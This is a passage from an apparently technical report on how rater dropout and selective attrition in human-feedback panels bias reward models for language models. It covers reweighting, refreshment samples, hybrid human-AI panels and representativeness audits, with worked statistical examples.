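*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* tested inverse probability weighting inside reward-model training, again with simulated feedback. With weighting, the share of the variation in true preferences that the reward model explained fell from 12% to 6% on one dataset, stayed at 15% on another, and rose from 55% to 59% on a third. A method that jointly estimated people's preferences and their chance of responding did much better, at 31%, 52% and 79%. But the plain weighting method also treated every answer without a click as disliked. Dropout doesn't create false dislikes like these, so the weak results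 are less informative about weighting a panel than they might seem.

### A test on offensive tweets

The most direct test of weighting annotators is a simulation by Eckman, Ma and colleagues, *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. Instead of changing the loss, it copies labels from the under-represented group. The developer calculates post-stratification weights, multiplies them all by a convenient constant, and adds this many copies of each label:

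copies = round(weight) − 1

The simulation used 3,000 real tweets, with simulated annotators in place of people. Half the imagined population, type A, was less likely than average to call a tweet offensive, and the other half, type B, was more likely. The difference from the average ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. Eckman, Ma and colleagues built four training sets:

| Training set | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
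|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed, fewer labels | 6 | 3 |
| Skewed, same number of labels | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, plus 3 copies |

In the smaller skewed set, A supplies two-thirds of the labels and B one-third, so the weights are 0.75 and 1.5. Multiplying by 4/3 turns these into 1 and 2, so the rule adds one copy of each B label.

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each set and measured its calibration, or how closely its predicted probabilities matched the share of annotators who called a tweet offensive. The skewed sets made calibration worse, especially as the two types moved further apart. The adjusted set did about as well as the representative one throughout. But the models' F1 scores, a common measure of how accurately they sort tweets into offensive and inoffensive, hardly differed between the four sets.

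F1 can miss the problem because it depends only on which side of the cutoff a prediction falls. If 70% of the population finds a tweet offensive but a skewed panel puts the figure at 60%, the model still labels it offensive and its F1 score doesn't change. Similarly, a reward model's score gap between two responses would shrink from 0.85 to 0.41, but it would pick the more popular response just as often, even though the size of the gap affects how the final system behaves. Developers therefore also need to compare predicted probabilities with the judgments of people outside the panel.

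The results for hate speech were unclear. Only about 17% of the original labels were positive, and many tweets had so few positive labels that type A annotators could hardly give fewer. Calibration was unstable, the adjusted set did no better than the skewed ones, and the representative set did worst over part of the range. On ambiguous tweets, where 40–60% of the original annotators had said yes, PAIR improved calibration for both hate speech and offensive language. This is encouraging, since a panel's make-up probably matters most for close calls.

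The simulation made weighting easier because annotators differed systematically only by type, and PAIR was given everyone's type. Eckman, Ma and colleagues also generated each training set only once. Their results are good evidence that weights can correct a model when they use the right trait, but not that developers will be able to identify that trait.

Copying is also less precise than weighting the loss, because each weight has to be rounded to a whole number. In the two-group example, weights of 1.56 and 0.74 round to 2 and 1, which gives X 54.2% instead of 55%. A weight of 1.4 would round to 1 and have no effect.

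### How much demographic traits can correct

Developers usually know people's ages or countries at best, and these predict values poorly. Suppose nobody recorded who belonged to A or B, but 70% of A is young and only 30% of B is. Age then seems closely related to people's tastes, but weighting the shrunken panel by age raises X's share only from 46.0% to 47.3%, about a seventh of the way to the true figure of 55%.

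Sana and colleagues used a panel that matched US adults on seven traits, but only 56 of its 145 members came from the American part of the dataset. Matching on traits can therefore mislead, and the researchers acknowledge that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values".

Some traits are still worth weighting by, especially age. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over, so a panel that lost its older members would overrate it. The study corrected its rankings using multilevel regression and post-stratification, which estimates how each group's preferences differ from the average, pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, and combines them using census shares. This works better for small groups than simple weighting.

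Raters' earlier judgments are probably more useful than demographics for weighting a feedback panel, because they record the tastes the developer is trying to preserve. They are also specific to the task. A rater's past choices between long and short answers should help correct a later estimate about length, but may not help much in predicting how she would want a model to discuss immigration.

### Noise from large weights

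Uneven weights make an estimate depend more heavily on fewer people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple formula for the cost, the same calculation used earlier for raters' uneven hours:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For the two-group panel after three rounds, this gives about 467, down from 536 actual members. The typical sampling error of X's share rises from about 2.1 to 2.3 percentage points, a small price for removing a bias of nine points. (The formula is approximate, and works best when the weights have little to do with how variable people's judgments are.)

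Weighting loses more precision as a group disappears. After ten rounds at the same rates, only 14 members of A and 174 of B would remain. Each A member would need a weight of about 6.7, and the 188 people would give only as much precision as about 52 equally weighted people. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) warns that weighted estimates become unstable when some groups of annotators have very little chance of appearing in the data.

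A common remedy is to cap the weights. A cap of 3 would double the effective sample to about 105, but X's share would be 45.5%, compared with 34% without any weights, so the reward model would favour Y again. The developer has to choose between a noisy estimate that is right on average and a steadier one that is known to be biased towards B.

The DRO method described earlier trains for the worst-served group. It needs no record of who belongs to which group, but it isn't designed to match the population, so a small group that the model serves badly can count for more than its share.

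### Privacy

Weighting by religion or politics means asking raters about them, and some will reasonably object to telling an employer. Others may lie. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite evidence that some crowd workers give false demographic answers to protect their privacy. Such answers would put people in the wrong groups and make the weights less accurate.

A data vendor could keep the answers and pass on only the weights. This helps, but the weights can still reveal which group someone is in. If everyone in A has a weight of 1.56 and everyone in B has 0.74, anyone who sees the weights and knows how they were calculated can tell the two groups apart. Broader categories reveal less but make the correction weaker. Using earlier judgments avoids the extra questions, but the developer still has to store each person's choices under an identifier, and choices about political prompts can be as revealing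 as a questionnaire.

### When a few people stand for many

In 2016 the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times ran an election poll with a panel of about 3,000 people. One of them, a 19-year-old Black man from Illinois, supported Donald Trump. His weight was sometimes 30 times the average and 300 times the smallest. *Illinois African-American Republican teen blamed for huge national poll skew* (Miller, 2016) quotes an account saying he could improve Trump's margin by a point on his own. This is plausible, since a weight of 30 in a panel of 3,000 is 1% of the total. By Kish's formula, one such weight would reduce the effective size of an otherwise equally weighted panel of 3,000 to 2,340.

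An ordinary poll might have included him once, and the next heavily weighted young Black voter would probably have supported Hillary Clinton. But a panel goes back to the same people, so the error didn't average out, as the political blog Hot Air (2016) explains.

The Los Angeles Times replied in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn't distorting the polling averages* (2016) that weighting wasn't the whole reason for the poll's unusual results. But weighting does seem to have mattered. Princeton Election Consortium's *The Virtues of the L.A. Times Poll* attributes the results to weighting by unusually detailed categories, and reports that they moved closer to the polling average when Ernie Tedeschi reweighted the same data using census demographics. This shift doesn't prove that the new figures were right, but it shows how much the choice of categories can change a result when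 the people and their opinions stay the same.

A feedback panel has the same problem. After ten rounds, the 14 remaining members of A would carry half the total weight, or about 3.5% each. If one of them strongly preferred bullet points, the reward model could learn that as a preference of the whole group, and learn it again every round. A developer can limit this by using broad categories and checking the most heavily weighted raters with hidden repeats.

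Those measures make the estimate more reliable, but they give no say to the 486 members of A who left, which matters if the panel is meant to be what Coyne calls an authority.

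## Bringing in new raters with refreshment samples

Weighting failed in the two-group example because the members of group A who most favoured response X had left. The weighted panel gave X 45% support, while the population gave it 55%. A developer can discover an error like this by drawing a refreshment sample, which means picking new people at random from the target population and giving them the same comparisons as the continuing panel.

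Suppose 400 new raters judge the pair, and 55% of them choose X. The standard error is about 2.5 percentage points for the newcomers and 2.3 for the weighted panel, which makes it about 3.4 points for the difference between them. The ten-point gap is roughly three times that, too large to put down to chance. With only 100 newcomers, the gap would be less than two standard errors, and the usual statistical test would miss it slightly more than half the time.

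### Refilling a panel

Many panels bring in new people simply to keep their numbers up. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, which followed Austrian voters, aimed for 3,000 respondents in every wave after the first. A data vendor that replaces each rater who quits does the same. This keeps the work moving, but once the newcomers' judgments are mixed with everyone else's, the developer has nothing to compare the panel with. To use new raters for measurement, the developer has to keep their judgments separate from the existing panel's, at least at first.

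Refilling also does little to bring back the kinds of people who left. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that substitutes tend to resemble the people who take part in a survey more than those who don't. Substitutes also have to accept an invitation. Suppose half the population is patient and half impatient, and that 60% of patient people accept rating work but only 20% of impatient people do. If the vendor keeps inviting people until someone accepts, a patient person will fill each vacancy 75% of the time, even if every rater who left was impatient.

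Carefully matching substitutes to the people they replace can help. When a household didn't take part in the 2013 Belgian Health Interview Survey, the organisers approached another of the same size in the same area, with a main member of similar age. Demarest, Molenberghs and colleagues (2017), in *Sample substitution can be an acceptable data-collection strategy*, found no significant differences between the health estimates from substitutes and those from households in the initial sample. But the comparison included only people who had agreed to an interview, so it can't show how those who refused would have answered. The matching also ignored nationality, although households headed by a non-Belgian took part less often (48.5% against 56.7%).

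A developer who replaces a 50-year-old German rater with another 50-year-old German faces the same difficulty, because the two may still differ in whether they like long answers. *The Spanish Political Attitudes Panel (12 waves)* likewise notes that quotas can make up for lost age groups or education levels more easily than for lost political interest.

### Rotating panels

A rotating panel supplies refreshment samples automatically. Suppose a developer recruits 100 random people each month and keeps each for six months. Every month, 100 new raters work alongside five older cohorts that have already lost some members. Deng and colleagues point out that the new raters can serve as a refreshment sample only if the organisers select each cohort at random and give it the same questionnaire. The developer would therefore have to show every cohort some of the same comparisons, even if the rest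 of their work differed.

New cohorts also include people who have joined the population since the panel began. *Health in Germany* describes a plan to add a cohort to a German health panel every two years, partly because births, deaths and migration can change a population quickly. A chatbot's user population can change even faster.

### Finding out who left

Newcomers' answers show what the population thinks now, but not which panel members left. Hirano and colleagues (1998) combine those answers with the panel's records, using a method that Deng and colleagues explain.

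Suppose 1,000 panel members judge a pair of responses, and 600 choose X. By the second round 350 have left. The remaining 650 judge the pair again, and so does a random group of newcomers, half of whom choose X. Every original member belongs in one of eight cells:

| First choice, then current preference | Stayed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| X, then X | 320 | a |
| X, then Y | 100 | 180 − a |
| Y, then X | 80 | 100 − a |
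| Y, then Y | 150 | 70 + a |

The panel's records fill the four cells for people who stayed. They also show that 350 people left, 180 of whom had chosen X in the first round. If we estimate from the newcomers that half the population now prefers X, then about 500 of the original 1,000 members should prefer it too. Only 400 of those who stayed do, so about 100 of those who left must also prefer X.

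That makes seven constraints on eight unknown cells, which leaves one number, a, undetermined. It is the number of leavers who would have chosen X both times, and it could be anything from 0 to 100.

Hirano and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that earlier and current answers affect staying separately:

log-odds of staying = α₀ + α₁ × (chose X before) + α₂ × (prefers X now)

Under this assumption, preferring X now multiplies a person's odds of staying by the same factor, whatever they chose before. Only a = 80 satisfies this assumption. People who now prefer X then have odds of four to one of staying (320 to 80, and 80 to 20), while those who now prefer Y have even odds (100 to 100, and 150 to 150). So α₁ is zero and α₂ is log 4, about 1.4.

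α₂ shows whether dropout depends on the unrecorded answer. If it is zero, the data are missing at random, and the panel's earlier answers are enough to correct for dropout. Here, that correction would miss a drop in support for X. Among the people who stayed, 76% of those who first chose X still prefer it, and 35% of those who first chose Y have switched to X. Applying these rates to all 1,000 members puts support for X at about 60%, the same as in the first round, but it has actually fallen to 50%. If 60% of the newcomers had preferred X, α₂ would have been close to zero.

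The result also provides weights for the raters who stayed. People who now prefer X had an 80% chance of staying, so each one who remains gets a weight of 1.25. People who now prefer Y had a 50% chance, so each gets a weight of 2. The developer can apply these weights to comparisons the newcomers never saw, but this corrects those comparisons only if the same preferences explain the dropout. *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition* (Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that raking can do the calculation for a close variant of the model. In this example, raking takes a single pass. *Bayesian Latent Pattern Mixture Models for Handling Attrition in Panel Studies* (Si, 2015) extends the approach to surveys with many questions, which are closer to the work of a rater who judges hundreds of pairs.

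### Testing the method on simulated dropout

Deng and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated datasets, each with 10,000 panel members and 5,000 newcomers. They made dropout depend strongly on the second answer, then compared the refreshment model with one that assumed the data were missing at random. In another 100 datasets, they violated the refreshment model's added assumption by making people who answered "yes" both times especially likely to stay.

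| Quantity (in log-odds) | True value | Missing-at-random model | Refreshment model | Refreshment model, assumption broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for a "yes" in the second round | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Effect of first answer on second | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Effect of first answer on staying | −0.70 | −0.45 | −0.70 | −0.35 |
| Effect of second answer on staying | 1.30 | Set to 0 | 1.31 | 1.89 |

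A baseline of 0.30 means a 57% chance of a "yes", while 0.54 means 63%. The missing-at-random model's 95% intervals for the baseline did not contain the true value in any of the 500 datasets, while the refreshment model's intervals contained it 98% of the time. The refreshment model also performed well when the data were missing at random, so researchers can use it without knowing in advance which kind of dropout has occurred.

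When the added assumption failed, the refreshment model estimated the baseline chance at about 53%. Its standard errors stayed small, so a researcher would have seen no sign of the problem in the output. Deng and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several plausible values for the missing combined effect to see whether the conclusions change. In the example with 1,000 members, this means trying other values of a.

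The assumption matters less if the developer only wants to know the current level of support. The 50% in the example comes directly from the newcomers, so it doesn't depend on a. The value of a affects only the estimate of who left and any weights based on it.

### An election panel that lost its most interested members

Deng and colleagues also applied the method to a real panel, run by the Associated Press and Yahoo News during the 2008 US presidential campaign. It asked Americans how much thought they had given to the candidates, and added random newcomers along the way. These are the shares who answered "a lot":

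| | Continuing panel | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | 29.8% | |
| January 2008 | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| October 2008 | 65.0% | 72.2% |

The January gap is less than one standard error, but the October gap is about three. The full model gave a similar result. There was no clear sign that dropout in January depended on people's current interest, but in October the odds of responding were only about a third as high for very interested people as for otherwise similar people. That estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 5% to 89%. The model's estimate was that 78% of the people missing in October were very interested.

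This was surprising because earlier research had found that politically interested people were more likely to stay in panels. Deng and colleagues suggest that extra payments may explain the result. The organisers paid more to people who had been slow to respond, and those people tended to be less interested in politics. A vendor that offers bonuses to raters who seem about to quit could skew its panel in a similar way.

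The newcomers might also have been unusually interested in politics. Someone with little interest may agree to a political survey a year before an election but refuse one a month before it. Deng and colleagues assumed that refusals to join caused no bias, and acknowledge that the correction would overstate the leavers' interest if this was wrong. Age could also explain some of the raw gap, since 34% of the October newcomers were over 60, compared with 25% of the original panel. The model does adjust for age.

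### New raters in a feedback panel

A developer can draw a random sample of its own user accounts, but it has no comparable list of the public. A crowd platform reaches only people who have signed up for paid tasks. People who are invited can also refuse, and the participation rate in the first wave of the Austrian panel was 9%.

Refusals do the most damage when people refuse for the same reason that others leave. If the members of group A who most favour X quit because rating bores them, similar people may turn down the invitation to join. Weighted by group, the newcomers would then give X 45%, the same as the panel, and the developer might conclude that weighting had worked. Agreement between newcomers and the panel is so only weak evidence that dropout did no harm.

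A large gap between newcomers and the people who stayed can mislead too. Franguridi and colleagues tried their method on the Understanding America Study, an internet panel in which 904 of 4,207 people dropped out between the first two waves. Before the correction, people with depression scored more than two points lower on a numeracy test. Afterwards, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But about 25% of the people who stayed had depression, compared with about 70% of the newcomers. Losing 21.5% of a panel can't shift a share by more than 21.5 points, so dropout alone can't explain a 45-point gap. The newcomers must also have differed for some other reason, perhaps recruitment or measurement, but the method treats the whole difference as an effect of dropout.

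#### Beginners and practised raters

New raters also lack experience, which may itself change how people judge. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (Okubo, 2026) shows that one refreshment sample can't separate the effect of experience from that of dropout without further assumptions.

Of the panel's 1,000 members, 400 stayed and now choose X. If the 350 who left had stayed and gained the same experience, anywhere from none to all of them might have chosen it too. Support for X in a fully practised panel would therefore have been between 40% and 75%, a range of 35 points, which equals the dropout rate. Support among newcomers is 50%, so practice could have lowered it by as much as 10 points, raised it by as much as 25, or had no effect.

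Okubo finds that a second refreshment sample at another time can help produce a single answer, but only with further questions at entry and stronger assumptions about how dropout works in each cohort. A simpler check is to compare the newcomers' answers with the stayers' first-round answers to the same anchor items, because both groups were beginners when they gave them. Practice can't explain a difference between the two sets of answers, though a change in public opinion could.

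#### Newcomers who use AI

Some new raters may paste in AI answers, as contractors on OpenAI projects were fired for doing. Estimates of how common this is vary widely. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, cite a finding that more than a third of respondents on Prolific admitted using AI to write open-ended answers. Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,201 Prolific users in Germany for *Hybrid Panels*. Only 6% reported using AI to generate or choose answers, and 73% reported not using it at all. The second survey is more relevant to pairwise comparisons because it covered choosing answers as well as writing them, but some respondents may not have admitted using AI.

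If an AI chose X only 20% of the time and 6% of newcomers relied on it, their support for X would fall from 55% to about 53%. If a third relied on it, their support would fall to about 43%, which would seem to confirm the weighted panel's mistaken 45%.

### Mixing people and AI respondents

A developer could also openly use AI to supply answers the panel lacks. In August 2026 Romberg and colleagues proposed a "hybrid panel", a long-running survey in which both people and language models provide answers. They do not want AI to replace people. In one version, each person answers part of a questionnaire and a model predicts the rest. The parts rotate, so the person later answers questions the model once predicted, and the organisers can check how accurate those predictions were.

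This could suit a feedback panel. A rater might judge 60 pairs instead of 100, and a model would predict the other 40 from her record. This would be less tiring for her. Romberg and colleagues also plan to use statistical methods that correct a model's errors with human answers. Suppose the model predicts 50% support for X across 10,000 comparisons, but on a random 500 of these, people choose X six percentage points more often than predicted. The corrected estimate is 56%.

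Tests of whether AI fills in missing survey answers better than older methods have had mixed results. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) deleted half the answers to each question studied and compared several ways of restoring them. They then estimated how strongly each answer was linked to political ideology. When the chance of deletion depended on the answer itself, the 95% intervals for these estimates contained the true value about 88% of the time for both the strongest language model and a standard statistical method. The AI methods used hundreds to thousands of times more computing power.

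Wang and colleagues had somewhat better results with a survey of 946 Floridians about preparing for a hurricane. When missing answers came in blocks and depended on what people would have said, their AI method had a typical error about 4% smaller than the best standard method's. But its average bias was low because errors in opposite directions for different groups offset each other. The AI methods' predictions were also too low for the most vulnerable people, such as poor renters with health problems, whose answers are the most needed in a survey about disasters.

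Language models have more trouble simulating whole respondents. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how closely simulated respondents' full sets of answers matched those of real people in two US surveys. In the main tests, all six language models did worse than a simple procedure that drew each answer separately from the real totals. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) cites evidence that models also overestimate how well identity predicts attitudes. In the two-group example, such a model might make nearly every simulated member of A choose X, when only 80% of real members do.

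A hybrid panel could also create a new kind of self-selection. In the German survey, 83% of people said they would probably join an ordinary panel, but only 69% said so about a hybrid one. People willing to join the hybrid panel had more positive attitudes to AI, leaned further to the right, and were more often men. A hybrid panel that judges chatbots would therefore start with people who view them unusually favourably.

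#### What simulated leavers can't reveal

AI respondents are most tempting as stand-ins for people who have left, but they are unnecessary if the leavers' tastes haven't changed, or have changed in the same way as those of similar people who stayed. A model may predict the leavers' answers well in these cases, but earlier answers can be used instead, because the data are missing at random.

The difficulty comes when people leave because they have changed their minds. In the panel of 1,000, the records from the two rounds are the same whether current support for X is 50% or 60%. A model that uses only those records makes the same prediction in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Checking it against the remaining raters wouldn't expose the error, because it could predict all of them correctly and still be wrong about those who left.

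A language model's training data includes information that isn't in the panel's records. It may include complaints from people who gave up on a chatbot, which could suggest why some raters left. But people who post complaints are also a self-selected group, so a developer would still need answers from raters who left, or from a random sample of the population, to check the model's guess.

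## Auditing a panel for selective loss

A developer that has kept the right records can learn much about who has left its panel and whether their departure matters. The six steps below range from simple counts to retraining the reward model. Most of the methods come from household surveys and field experiments. The worked examples apply them to the two-group panel, where 1,000 raters shrink to 536 over three rounds and support for response X falls from 55% to 46%.

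### 1. Record who joins and who leaves

The developer gives each rater a lasting identifier and records when they joined, when and why they left, and how many comparisons they completed in each round. It can then follow each cohort of raters who joined in the same period.

Understanding Society, a large British household survey, publishes this kind of record every year. *Annual Report on Trends in Panel Attrition in Understanding Society, 2026 Edition* (Cabrera-Álvarez and Lynn, 2026) reports that 32.8% of the main sample's original adult members still took part in the fifteenth wave. In a newer sample that began in 2022–24, 68.0% took part in the second wave, 9.8 percentage points fewer than in the main sample at the same stage. The extra loss was spread fairly evenly across most groups, so the newer sample shrank faster without becoming much less representative.

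Panels tend to lose people fastest at the start, so a vendor that has just hired many raters will probably see departures rise even if conditions haven't changed. Comparing cohorts at the same stage avoids the common mistake of attributing this rise to worse conditions.

The reason for leaving matters too. Among the survey's members who were 70 or over at the start, only 18.5% still took part, but some of the others may have died without the organisers finding out. In a feedback panel, the ratings stop whether a rater resigns, is dismissed or has her project cancelled, so the cause is lost unless someone records it. Even a recorded reason may be wrong, since a rater who hates the work may blame her schedule out of politeness.

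These records reveal which raters leave fastest, but not whether they judged differently from the rest.

### 2. Split the change in the average

A panel's average can change because people leave, because people join, or because the people who stay change how they judge. If the panelists in every round judge the same anchor items, the developer can separate these three causes.

Suppose 1,000 raters choose the shorter answer 55% of the time. Then 300 leave and 300 new raters join. Those who left had chosen the shorter answer 69% of the time, and those who stayed 49%. In the next round, those who stayed choose it 52% of the time and the new raters 62%.

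| Source of change | Calculation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers | 0.3 × (49 − 69) | −6 |
| Stayers who changed | 52 − 49 | +3 |
| Newcomers | 0.3 × (62 − 52) | +3 |

The effects add up to zero, so the average is still 55%. A developer who tracked only the average would think nothing had happened.

The split is partly a matter of convention. Comparing the newcomers with the stayers' earlier figure of 49% would attribute 3.9 points to newcomers and 2.1 to changes among stayers. The leavers' effect would still be −6, but it is based on judgments they made before leaving, so it misses any later change of mind. The newcomers' effect also doesn't separate their tastes from their inexperience.

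### 3. Compare later leavers with stayers

The developer can look back at the first round, when everyone was still present, and ask whether the people who later left were already judging differently. Becketti, Gould and colleagues (1988), in *The Panel Study of Income Dynamics after Fourteen Years*, did this for the PSID, which had lost 40% of its original members by 1981. The test fits an equation of this form:

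first-round judgment = a + b × (recorded traits) + c × (left later)

The number c is the average difference in judgments between people who later leave the panel and people with the same recorded traits who stay. If c is clearly different from zero, people's judgments help predict who leaves.

In the two-group panel, 65% of the people who later left chose X in the first round, compared with 46% of those who stayed. The difference disappears once the equation includes group membership, because leaving is unrelated to preference within each group. Weighting by group is therefore enough to correct for the attrition.

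Weighting by group membership isn't enough in the other version of the example, where the members of group A who most favoured X leave. Within that group, 91% of the leavers had chosen X in the first round, compared with 60% of the stayers. A test that compares the first-round choices of leavers and stayers within each group would reveal this gap, even though the weighted panel matches the population exactly on group membership.

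Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that this is essentially the same test as using first-round answers to predict who will leave, so running both adds little. They also explain that it misses people whose earnings fall just as they drop out of a survey, because their earlier answers don't show the drop. It would also miss a rater who comes to dislike the assistant's jokes after the first round.

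#### What a passed test means

Researchers sometimes read too much into a result that isn't statistically significant. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed staff at a US state transportation department through a trial of AI tools. People who answered only the first survey didn't differ significantly from those who answered both, so the study concluded that dropout was "largely random".

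Its figures don't establish that. The two groups' average ratings of how useful the tools were differed by 0.15 points, with a p-value of 0.31. If that p-value came from an ordinary comparison of averages, the data would be compatible with a difference of up to about 0.44 points, roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. The first survey also took place before the trial, so it couldn't identify people who left because they disliked using the tools.

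#### When the developer runs an experiment

A developer might offer half its raters a bonus and compare their judgments with those of the other half. It then has to check whether the comparison is fair for the raters who remain, and whether the result applies to everyone who started. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2022) propose a test for each question in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*. For the raters who remain, first-round judgments should match between the bonus and no-bonus raters who stayed, and between the bonus and no-bonus raters who left. For the result to apply to everyone, first-round judgments should match across all four groups.

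Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families whose children attended school, illustrates this. Before it began, about 87% of the children whom later surveys reached were enrolled, compared with about 61% of those whom the surveys lost. Each figure was nearly the same in villages with and without the programme. Comparing the remaining children in the two sets of villages therefore looks fair, but the result may not apply to the children whom the surveys lost. Adults' employment was between 46% and 49% in all four groups (reached or lost, with or without the programme), so the data gave no reason to doubt either that the comparison was fair or that its result applied to the adults who were lost.

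The same dropout can be harmful for one question but not another, so a developer should test judgments about length, tone and refusals separately.

In one review, 79% of the 77 experiments that had lost at least 1% of participants compared dropout rates between the treatment and control groups. Equal rates are weak evidence against selective loss, because a group offered a bonus might keep as many raters as the control group but different kinds of raters. Unequal rates can be harmless.

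Testing many outcomes creates false alarms. Most of the reviewed studies that compared baseline traits tested an average of 17 variables without correcting for the number of tests. At the 5% significance level, 17 independent tests would have about a 58% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts at that level would expect about 50 false alarms.

Failing to find a problem doesn't rule one out. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) applies attrition tests to data on the farm animals Progresa families owned, and warns that the test for families who stayed in the study might have missed a violation.

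### 4. Measure how uneven staying was

Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, summarise uneven participation in one number, the R-indicator:

R = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of people's chances of staying)

R is 1 if everyone is equally likely to stay. It is 0 if half the panel is certain to stay and the other half is certain to leave. In the two-group panel, the chance of lasting three rounds is 0.343 in group A and 0.729 in group B. Each is 0.193 from the average of 0.536, so the standard deviation is 0.193 and R is about 0.61.

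R can fall while the response rate rises. In a 1998 Dutch survey, a second month of interviewing raised the response rate from 47.2% to 59.7%, but mostly by reaching more of the same kinds of people. The share of respondents with at least one foreign-born parent fell from 12.9% to 12.5%, further below the 15.0% in the full sample.

The R-indicator also limits how large the bias can be. The dropout formula puts the bias at Cov(p, y)/mean(p), where p is the chance of staying and y the judgment. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a choice between two responses is at most 0.5. It follows that

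size of bias ≤ (1 − R) / (4 × mean(p))

For the two-group panel, this gives a limit of 0.386/(4 × 0.536), or 18 percentage points. The actual bias is nine points. It would reach the limit only if raters' judgments were perfectly correlated with their chances of staying.

R is misleading unless it is reported with the average chance of staying. In the earlier survey, 3.3% of the people who prefer X respond and 2.7% of the others do. R is 0.994, which looks almost perfect, yet the bias is five points. The formula divides by the participation rate, which is very low here, so it gives a limit of exactly five points.

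The greater weakness is that the developer can't observe a person's chance of staying and has to estimate it from recorded traits. Suppose the developer has recorded only age, and 70% of group A and 30% of group B are young. Young raters have a 46% chance of staying and older ones a 61% chance. R rises to about 0.85 and the supposed limit on the bias falls to seven points, less than the true bias of nine. If no recorded trait helps predict who stays, R is 1.

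The estimate of R is also too high for small panels, for a similar reason. Schouten and colleagues give the extreme example of a sample of ten, where no trait would be a significant predictor, so the estimate would again be 1. Developers should therefore publish the traits used and the panel's size with the score, and use the same traits when comparing rounds.

R is easy to calculate. *weightflow* (2026), a free survey package, reports it automatically when users weight for nonresponse, along with the variable that contributes most to the unevenness. Maslovskaya and Lugtig (2022), in *Representativeness in six waves of CROss-National Online Survey (CRONOS) panel*, used R to track an online panel in Estonia, Great Britain and Slovenia. In all three countries, the oldest people and those with less education contributed most to the lack of representativeness.

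#### The Global Representativeness Index

R measures how unevenly people stay. The Global Representativeness Index measures how closely the people on the panel match the target population. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, divide the population into groups and compare each group's share of the population, q, with its share of the sample, p:

GRI = 1 − ½ × Σ|p − q|

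A score of 0.7 means that 30% of the sample would have to change groups for a perfect match. Unlike R, the index doesn't require an estimate of the chance of taking part, so it also works for volunteers.

Hadfield and Konya scored seven waves of Global Dialogues, a survey of attitudes to AI with about 1,000 participants per wave. The survey scored 0.99 for gender alone but only 0.33–0.36 for country, gender and age combined. The combined measure divides the world into 2,699 groups, so even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 would score only 0.79.

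A panel can score well despite a serious problem. Group A's share of the two-group panel has fallen from 50% to 32%, which gives a score of 0.82. Hadfield and Konya call anything above 0.8 "excellent", but this panel's majority preference has flipped from X to Y.

A panel can also get a perfect score and still misrepresent people's views. Suppose the keenest supporters of X leave group A, and the developer refills both groups to 500 with people who resemble the remaining members. The index is then 1.0, but X gets 45% instead of 55%. Hadfield and Konya acknowledge that a sample can match the population and still give biased results if the people sampled from each group aren't typical of that group.

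Election polls overestimated Joe Biden's lead in 2020. According to the polling firm SSRS, a common explanation was that Donald Trump's supporters had responded less often than other people with the same demographic traits. Values can also affect who stays on a feedback panel, and two people of the same age, sex and country may want very different things from a chatbot.

### 5. Calculate the worst case

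The developer can also calculate the range of possible results without assuming anything about the people who left. In the two-group panel, about 247 of the 536 remaining raters choose X. Support among the original 1,000 would be about 25% if none of the 464 missing raters chose X and about 71% if all of them did. This range includes 50%, so the developer can't tell which response the original panel would prefer.

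The range is 46 points wide because 46% of the panel is missing. The statistician William Cochran tried this approach for surveys in 1953 but gave it up because the ranges were often too wide to be useful, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts. The economist Charles Manski later made it the starting point for a method that adds assumptions one at a time. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each assumption narrows the range:

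| Assumption about the missing raters | Possible support for X |
|---|---|
| None | 25–71% |
| They favour X at least as much as the stayers do | 46–71% |
| Their support is within 20 points of the stayers' | 37–55% |
| Their support is within 10 points of their own first-round figure | 50–60% |
| They judge like the stayers in their own group | 55% |

Only the last two assumptions put X ahead, and the fourth does so by less than half a point. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that treating answers as missing at random, as in the last row, produces a single figure but may greatly reduce credibility. A developer who reports 55% should also report the assumptions behind it.

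Ordinary margins of error leave out this uncertainty. Sampling error alone would give the 46% a margin of about four points. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* proposes a total margin of error that includes the worst possible effect of missing answers. With no assumptions, the best estimate by this standard is close to the middle of the range, here 48%, with a total margin of about 23 points.

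A bigger panel wouldn't solve the problem if it lost people in the same way. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) proves that when people's chance of answering depends on their answer, the link between the two doesn't weaken as the population grows.

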